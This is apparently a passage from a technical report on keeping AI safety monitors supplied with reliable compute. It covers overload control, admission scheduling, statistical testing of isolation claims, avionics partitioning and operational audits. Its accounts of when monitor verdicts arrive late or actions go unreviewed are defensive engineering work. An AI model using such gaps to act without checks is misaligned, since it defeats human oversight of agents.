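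*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) named the pattern, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook as examples. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) then examined 22 cases at 11 organisations and attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures. It relied on public incident reports, which companies mostly write about their worst outages. It is therefore good evidence that these failures can be severe, but it can't show how often they happen.

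Google's June 2025 outage had a similar phase. Engineers finished switching off the faulty quota check within 40 minutes, and smaller regions began to recover. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. The longest delay Google reported was in us-central1, which took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully. Engineers had to limit how quickly copies could restart and send some traffic to other databases. Google doesn't call this a metastable failure, and its report doesn't show whether the region would have recovered without help.

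Google blamed the lack of randomised exponential backoff. With exponential backoff, a sender waits longer after each failed attempt, such as one second, then two, then four. Randomising the waits keeps senders from all retrying at once. If 12,000 senders retry at the same moment, they give the example monitor two minutes of work. If the retries are spread over 20 minutes, they add ten requests per second to the usual 80, which the monitor can handle.

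Backoff helps with short overloads, but it only postpones the extra work in a long one. Each request still produces four attempts, so the average load is still 320. Claude Code, for instance, retries many failed requests up to ten times with exponential backoff, according to Anthropic. A retry budget limits the total number of attempts. If senders may make only one retry for every ten new requests, 80 new requests produce at most 88 attempts and the monitor recovers. A sender that has reached a provider's rate limit should also wait, since retrying doesn't raise the limit.

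Backoff and retry budgets work only if senders follow them. The monitor's operator can protect it directly with admission control, which refuses a request on arrival if the monitor won't be able to answer in time. The queue cap in the earlier example is a simple version. The monitor should also discard requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so that it uses its capacity on verdicts that are still needed.

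If the operator has to refuse some requests, it makes sense to refuse the least valuable ones first. The value of a monitor's check depends on how much harm the action could do, rather than on how much the customer pays, which is how a company would normally rank requests. A free user's agent that is about to delete files should therefore be checked before a large customer's agent that is reading files.

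### Admitting work only when the monitor can check it

These defences all deal with work that has already reached the monitor. An operator can prevent most overloads by controlling how much monitored work starts. Before a task begins, the scheduler sets aside the monitor capacity the task will need, and if there isn't enough left, the task waits. When the task ends, the scheduler releases that capacity for the next one.

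In the example, 1,200 agents each produce one check every ten seconds, and the monitor can handle 100 checks per second. If the operator keeps 10% of that capacity free for short peaks, the scheduler starts 900 agents and leaves 300 waiting. Like blocking, this delays work, but a task that hasn't started holds no GPU memory and can't leave a job half done. The scheduler also needs to enforce each task's share of the monitor's capacity while the task runs. Then, if a task produces more checks than expected, only that task should slow down.

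For an after-the-fact monitor, the scheduler can use the age of the backlog instead. It might stop admitting new tasks when the oldest unread transcript is ten minutes old, and pause running tasks at 20 minutes. Running tasks continue after admission stops, so the load falls gradually. If task durations are exponentially distributed with an average of 30 minutes, the load falls from 120 checks per second to 100 in about five and a half minutes. The delay grows by only about half a minute more in that time.

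The design also frees the hardware that the monitor needs. In the fleet with 8,333 GPUs for monitored work and 1,667 for monitors, if a fault takes out 10% of the monitors' GPUs, about 833 GPUs of monitored work have to stop. The operator can load the monitor's model onto 139 of them and restart work on the other 694. The fleet has then lost less than 2% of its monitored work, and every action still gets checked. If the monitored work had continued at full speed, 10% of it would have gone unchecked, and nobody would have had a reason to give up any GPUs.

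The drawback is that a fault in the monitor now stops other work, which is the problem Google set out to remove from Service Control. Some shortages will be false alarms or will affect work that matters more than the missing checks, so somebody needs to be able to override the rule. Google had built an off switch for its new quota check in advance, and it still took about 25 minutes to get the switch ready and 40 to apply it everywhere. A developer would want a faster switch that covers only named, low-risk work, expires after a set time and queues every unchecked action for later review. The team whose work is waiting shouldn't control the switch.

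## Testing whether an isolation guarantee holds

An operator who has reserved GPUs, set priorities and planned for shortages still doesn't know whether the monitor's verdicts will arrive on time. Nearly any arrangement works when demand is low, so the operator has to test it under bad conditions, against a claim specific enough for the test to disprove.

### From a promise to a testable claim

No measurement could contradict the statement "the monitor has guaranteed capacity". A testable version specifies at least five things.

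| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Workload | Up to 50 actions per second, each up to 500 tokens long, with verdicts of up to 200 tokens |
| Neighbours | Any jobs that the scheduler may place on the same server |
| Deadline | 1.5 seconds |
| Percentile | 99.9% of verdicts on time |
| Period | Every hour |

With even traffic, this claim allows 3.6 seconds of late verdicts in an hour. A monthly period would allow 43 minutes in a row.

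The operator should measure latency from when the agent submits its action, because starting when the monitor picks up the request leaves out the time in the queue. Timeouts, refusals and lost requests should count as misses. Otherwise a monitor that drops its slowest requests will look faster than one that finishes them.

A test program can also undercount delays if it waits for each verdict before sending the next action. Suppose 50 simulated agents each wait this way, verdicts normally take one second, and the monitor freezes for ten seconds during a 100-second test. Each agent has one late verdict, so the program records 50 late verdicts out of about 4,500. A program that kept sending 50 actions per second through the freeze would record more than 500 out of 5,000. The second method is right for simulating customer traffic, which keeps arriving when the monitor is slow.

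### Four stages of testing

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor alone | Whether the deadline is achievable at all | Anything about isolation |
| Beside neighbours that each saturate one resource | Which shared resources can delay the monitor, and by how much | How often this happens, or what several resources do together |
| Beside realistic mixtures of jobs | How often the monitor is late in ordinary use | Rare combinations, and jobs that nobody has written yet |
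| During failures and reconfiguration | Delays while the system is changing | Failures that nobody thought to cause |

The first stage, in which the monitor runs alone, should use the same GPU slice, clock settings and server as the later ones. Without this baseline, nobody can tell how much of a later delay other workloads caused. If the monitor needs 1.4 seconds to return 99.9% of its verdicts even when it runs alone, a slight disturbance will break a 1.5-second limit.

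In the second stage, the operator runs one hostile neighbour at a time. One saturates the GPU's memory bandwidth, another its cache, and others the host processor, PCIe link, disk, network card or power supply. The benchmark from VG and PS has separate tests for many of these resources. Several report a job's performance beside a neighbour as a fraction of its performance alone, so 1.0 means the neighbour had no effect. The operator should try neighbours of several sizes, because the copying kernels described earlier slowed each other most at a medium size.

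Hardware logs can help explain a failure. Martín and colleagues traced the interference on the Jetson Orin Nano to its power limit by logging the GPU's clock speed, power and temperature. When they repeated the test on the larger Orin AGX, they fixed its clock at the smaller board's top speed, so a faster clock couldn't explain the improvement. The larger board also had more memory bandwidth, though, so power was not the only difference.

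For the third stage, the operator can replay jobs recorded on its own cluster. This gives the best estimate of how often the monitor will be late next week, if next week's jobs are similar to the recorded ones.

In the fourth stage, the operator removes a GPU, restarts the serving engine or resizes a slice while the monitor is under its full claimed load. In *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review of research on computers that run tasks of differing importance, Burns and Davis (2022) warn that a system can meet its deadlines in every mode of operation and still miss them while changing modes. For example, a monitor might be fast enough in both its old slice and its new one but fall 900 actions behind during the 18-second resize described earlier.

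### How many requests a test needs

If 2,995 independent requests all meet their deadlines, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests miss. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* on-time requests in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. A monitor with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to pass.

The number of requests needed is roughly three divided by the permitted miss rate. Checking a limit of 1 in 100 takes 299 requests without a miss, and checking a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. VG and PS's benchmark takes 100 measurements per test by default, which is enough to detect a large slowdown but far too few to check a limit of 1 in 1,000.

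A test that allows no misses can also fail a good monitor. If the true miss rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, the monitor has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 requests. The operator could plan a longer test that allows one miss in about 4,740 requests, or two in about 6,290, but it has to choose before seeing the results. If it repeats the 2,995-request test until a run has no misses, a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

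These figures all assume independent requests, but requests from the same minute usually aren't independent because they run alongside the same neighbouring jobs in the same state. Suppose a neighbouring training job saves its progress for one minute in every hour and makes every verdict late during that minute. The true miss rate is then 1.7%, about 17 times the limit. At 50 requests per second, the operator can collect 2,995 requests in one minute. If that minute starts at a random time, it has about a 97% chance of avoiding the busy minute, in which case the monitor passes with no misses.

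A common rough correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Here *m* is the number of requests per minute, and *r* measures how strongly requests in the same minute tend to be late together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all late or all on time). With 3,000 requests per minute and an *r* of 0.1, each minute counts as about ten independent requests, so the test needs about five hours. It needs about 50 hours if *r* is 1, because each minute then counts as only one request. If no requests miss the deadline, the operator can estimate *r* using a tighter deadline that some do miss. Neighbouring minutes may also resemble each other, so the test should cover several days.

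Another solution is to pick the 2,995 requests at random from a whole month of traffic. In the example, about 50 of them would fall in busy minutes and the monitor would clearly fail. An operator that logs every verdict can count the month's misses without sampling. It then needs statistics only to predict the next month, and no sample size can account for the effect of a neighbour that arrives after the test.

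### Partitioning in aircraft

Aircraft designers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot or flight management, its own computer. A fault in one function seldom reached another, but a large airliner could need as many as 50 processors for its major functions. Newer designs run several functions on shared computers and use partitioning to keep the functions apart.

Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, distinguishes spatial from temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning stops software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, or commanding its devices. Temporal partitioning stops that software from affecting the service another partition gets from shared resources, including how quickly and regularly the service arrives. Temporal partitioning is therefore very close to performance isolation.

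By Rushby's standard, partitioning succeeds if software in other partitions has no effect on a partition's behaviour or performance. Engineers can then test a function while the other partitions are empty and expect the same results when they are full. A monitor isolated this well would need only the first stage of testing, with the other partitions empty. Rushby notes that the standard needs qualifying when functions exchange data, and that partitioning isn't meant to protect a function from the failure of its own processor.

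Temporal partitioning became harder when processors gained several cores. The operating system can give each partition fixed turns on a single core, but partitions on different cores run at the same time and compete for cache and memory. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics software, points out that scheduling alone can isolate partitions on one core but not across several.

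Certification authorities from several continents addressed this in CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), a position paper known as CAST-32A that was not official guidance. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, then issued *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed with a version that Green Hills Software, an operating-system vendor, describes as substantially identical.

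The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) describes one acceptable way to meet the rules for all but the least critical software. It centers on interference channels, which are properties of the platform that may cause interference between programs. Manufacturers identify the channels that could affect their software and check that their countermeasures work. For the two most critical levels of software, they also show that the programs' combined worst-case demand doesn't exceed what the processor can supply.

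How much testing is needed depends on how well the platform is partitioned. If a manufacturer shows that its platform robustly partitions both resources and time, it can test each program and work out its longest running time separately. Otherwise, it has to test any program still exposed to interference with all the other software running in its final configuration. A cluster operator could follow the same rule, which would require testing monitors alongside busy workloads on the same hardware until it had evidence that the monitors were completely isolated.

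### Mixed-criticality scheduling

Engineers also have to budget processor time for each task. They rarely know the longest time a task could take, so they use an estimate, which is larger when they need to be more certain. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, proposed giving each task several estimates, some more cautious than others. To check whether a task will meet its deadline, engineers choose every task's estimate according to how certain they need to be about the task they are checking.

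Suppose a critical task needs 1 millisecond of processor time in every 4. A less critical task runs every 2 milliseconds and has to finish within 2. It normally takes 1 millisecond, but the most cautious estimate is 2. A common rule gives priority to the task with the shorter deadline, which is the less critical one. If that task took 2 milliseconds every time, it would occupy the processor constantly and the critical task would never run. If the critical task goes first instead, it finishes after 1 millisecond, and the less critical task meets its 2-millisecond deadline as long as it takes its normal time. That is a strong enough guarantee for the less critical task.

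Vestal, an engineer at Honeywell, tested the idea on workloads from three real avionics systems. Their time budgets exceeded the longest measured times by an average of 21%, 72% and 34%. His methods increased the work each processor could guarantee by 11%, 42% and 59% compared with the traditional approach. The 42% and 59% gains also required splitting long critical tasks into short slices. Vestal called the results suggestive rather than conclusive because Honeywell hadn't collected the data for this purpose.

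Later researchers extended the model in Vestal's paper by having the scheduler drop less critical tasks when a critical one overruns. In the version Burns and Davis describe, the system starts in a normal mode in which every task has a guarantee. If a task exceeds its normal budget, the scheduler drops all less critical work so that critical tasks can use their larger budgets.

For a monitor that normally needs 1,667 GPUs but might need 2,857, this would be much like lending out the extra 1,190 and reclaiming them by preemption. Avionics engineers also prove in advance that critical tasks will meet their deadlines during the switch, but cluster schedulers generally come without such a proof.

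Some engineers object that "less critical" tasks still matter, and that the system needs a way to return to its normal mode. Burns and Davis think this criticism is partly misplaced, because a system built to the highest standards should never leave that mode. The mode switch is there mainly to support the proof. But a monitor's load can jump whenever a training run goes wrong, so an AI cluster might switch modes often.

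The gentler responses in their review are therefore more relevant to AI. The scheduler can let running jobs finish, run less critical tasks less often, give them smaller budgets, move them to other processors, or drop them, starting with the least important. Letting jobs finish would suit an after-the-fact monitor better than an inline one, because a training job could hold its GPUs for days.

A workload's importance can also differ from its criticality. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, complain that researchers use "criticality" for several related but distinct things. A safety experiment may matter a lot to a company and still lose little if it stops for an hour. An operator should therefore choose which work to stop based on how much harm a delay would cause, not on the project's overall value.

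### Whether these methods work on GPUs

Avionics methods may not suit AI clusters. Nvidia leaves much of its GPUs' internal behaviour undocumented, and outside researchers had to find the translation cache that MIG slices share. A research cluster gets new programs every day, while an aircraft runs a fixed set. The FAA's guidance doesn't cover systems that move running software between cores, and cluster schedulers constantly move jobs between machines. A monitor's running time also depends on the length of the transcript and the verdict. A worst-case limit on running time that allowed for all of this would probably be too long to be useful, and a shorter one might be wrong.

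However, aircraft processors also have proprietary internals, so the FAA prefers tests on the real processor in its final configuration. A simulation is less likely to reproduce how programs interfere with each other. The same reasoning favours testing a monitor on the GPUs and servers it will use.

An operator can also stop sharing a resource without understanding how it works. If the monitor has a whole GPU, no other workload can fill its cache, hold its registers or push out its address translations, whether or not Nvidia has documented these resources. A separate network card removes another set of channels. The host processor, power supply and wider network may still be shared, but this leaves far fewer resources to test.

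The operator can also reduce the variation by capping the length of transcripts and verdicts, and by switching only between a few layouts it has already tested. The FAA leaves room for a similar approach, in which a system selects from prequalified configurations. The FAA also suggests a "safety net", independent of the processor, that detects and contains its failures. For a monitor, this could be a simple timer on another machine that blocks high-risk actions when no verdict arrives in time, whatever caused the delay.

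These steps let an operator state a measured miss rate for a known list of neighbours and failures, though not a worst-case limit of the kind avionics engineers want. The measured rate is enough for many monitors if something else stops the most dangerous actions when a verdict is late.

### Checks in operation

Clusters change constantly, so a test result may not apply to later configurations. The operator needs to keep checking isolation after the monitor goes into service.

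A canary request is an artificial action with a known correct verdict, which the operator sends to the monitor at regular intervals. It should take the same route and have the same priority as real requests, or it will measure a different service. One canary per minute adds about 0.03% to a load of 50 requests per second and reveals a complete outage within about a minute. But at that rate, there is only a 1 in 12 chance that a canary will fall within a five-second freeze, so the operator still needs timing records for real requests.

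The operator should also record every action that the monitor reviewed late or didn't review, with the reason. The agents' systems should supply the list of actions, because a monitor can't count requests that never reached it. Suppose those systems record 1,000,000 actions in a day and the monitor records 985,000 verdicts. If rules that exempt actions from review account for 10,000 of the missing verdicts and timeouts account for 3,000, the remaining 2,000 are unexplained and somebody needs to investigate them.

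The published figures described earlier don't show how often a monitor met its deadline. OpenAI's 99.9% and the possible 10% gap that METR and Redwood Research later found in Codex reviews both measure coverage. Google reported only how long one disruption to its Gemini safety filter lasted. If the filter was completely down during the disruption, it was unavailable for about 0.3% of that month.

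Drills test the parts of the system that normal operation rarely uses. The operator might take away 10% of the monitor's GPUs during a busy hour, then measure how long the scheduler takes to replace them and check whether the backlog alarm goes off. A drill like this could expose a preemption setting that doesn't work, as in the Slurm cases described earlier. The first drills should use low-risk traffic. Drills are worth repeating after any major change to the scheduler, the hardware or the monitor's model.

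People can also defeat a reservation that the software enforces perfectly. A manager might lend the monitor's GPUs to a product launch for an afternoon and forget to return them. Each override should leave a record of who approved it, why, how much capacity it took and when it expires. An auditor can compare these records with the scheduler's logs to find unapproved changes, and with the monitor's records to count the reviews that were late or missing as a result. This audit is narrower than one of the company's overall compute shares, and it can run every week. The people who can override the reservation shouldn't be able to edit the logs.
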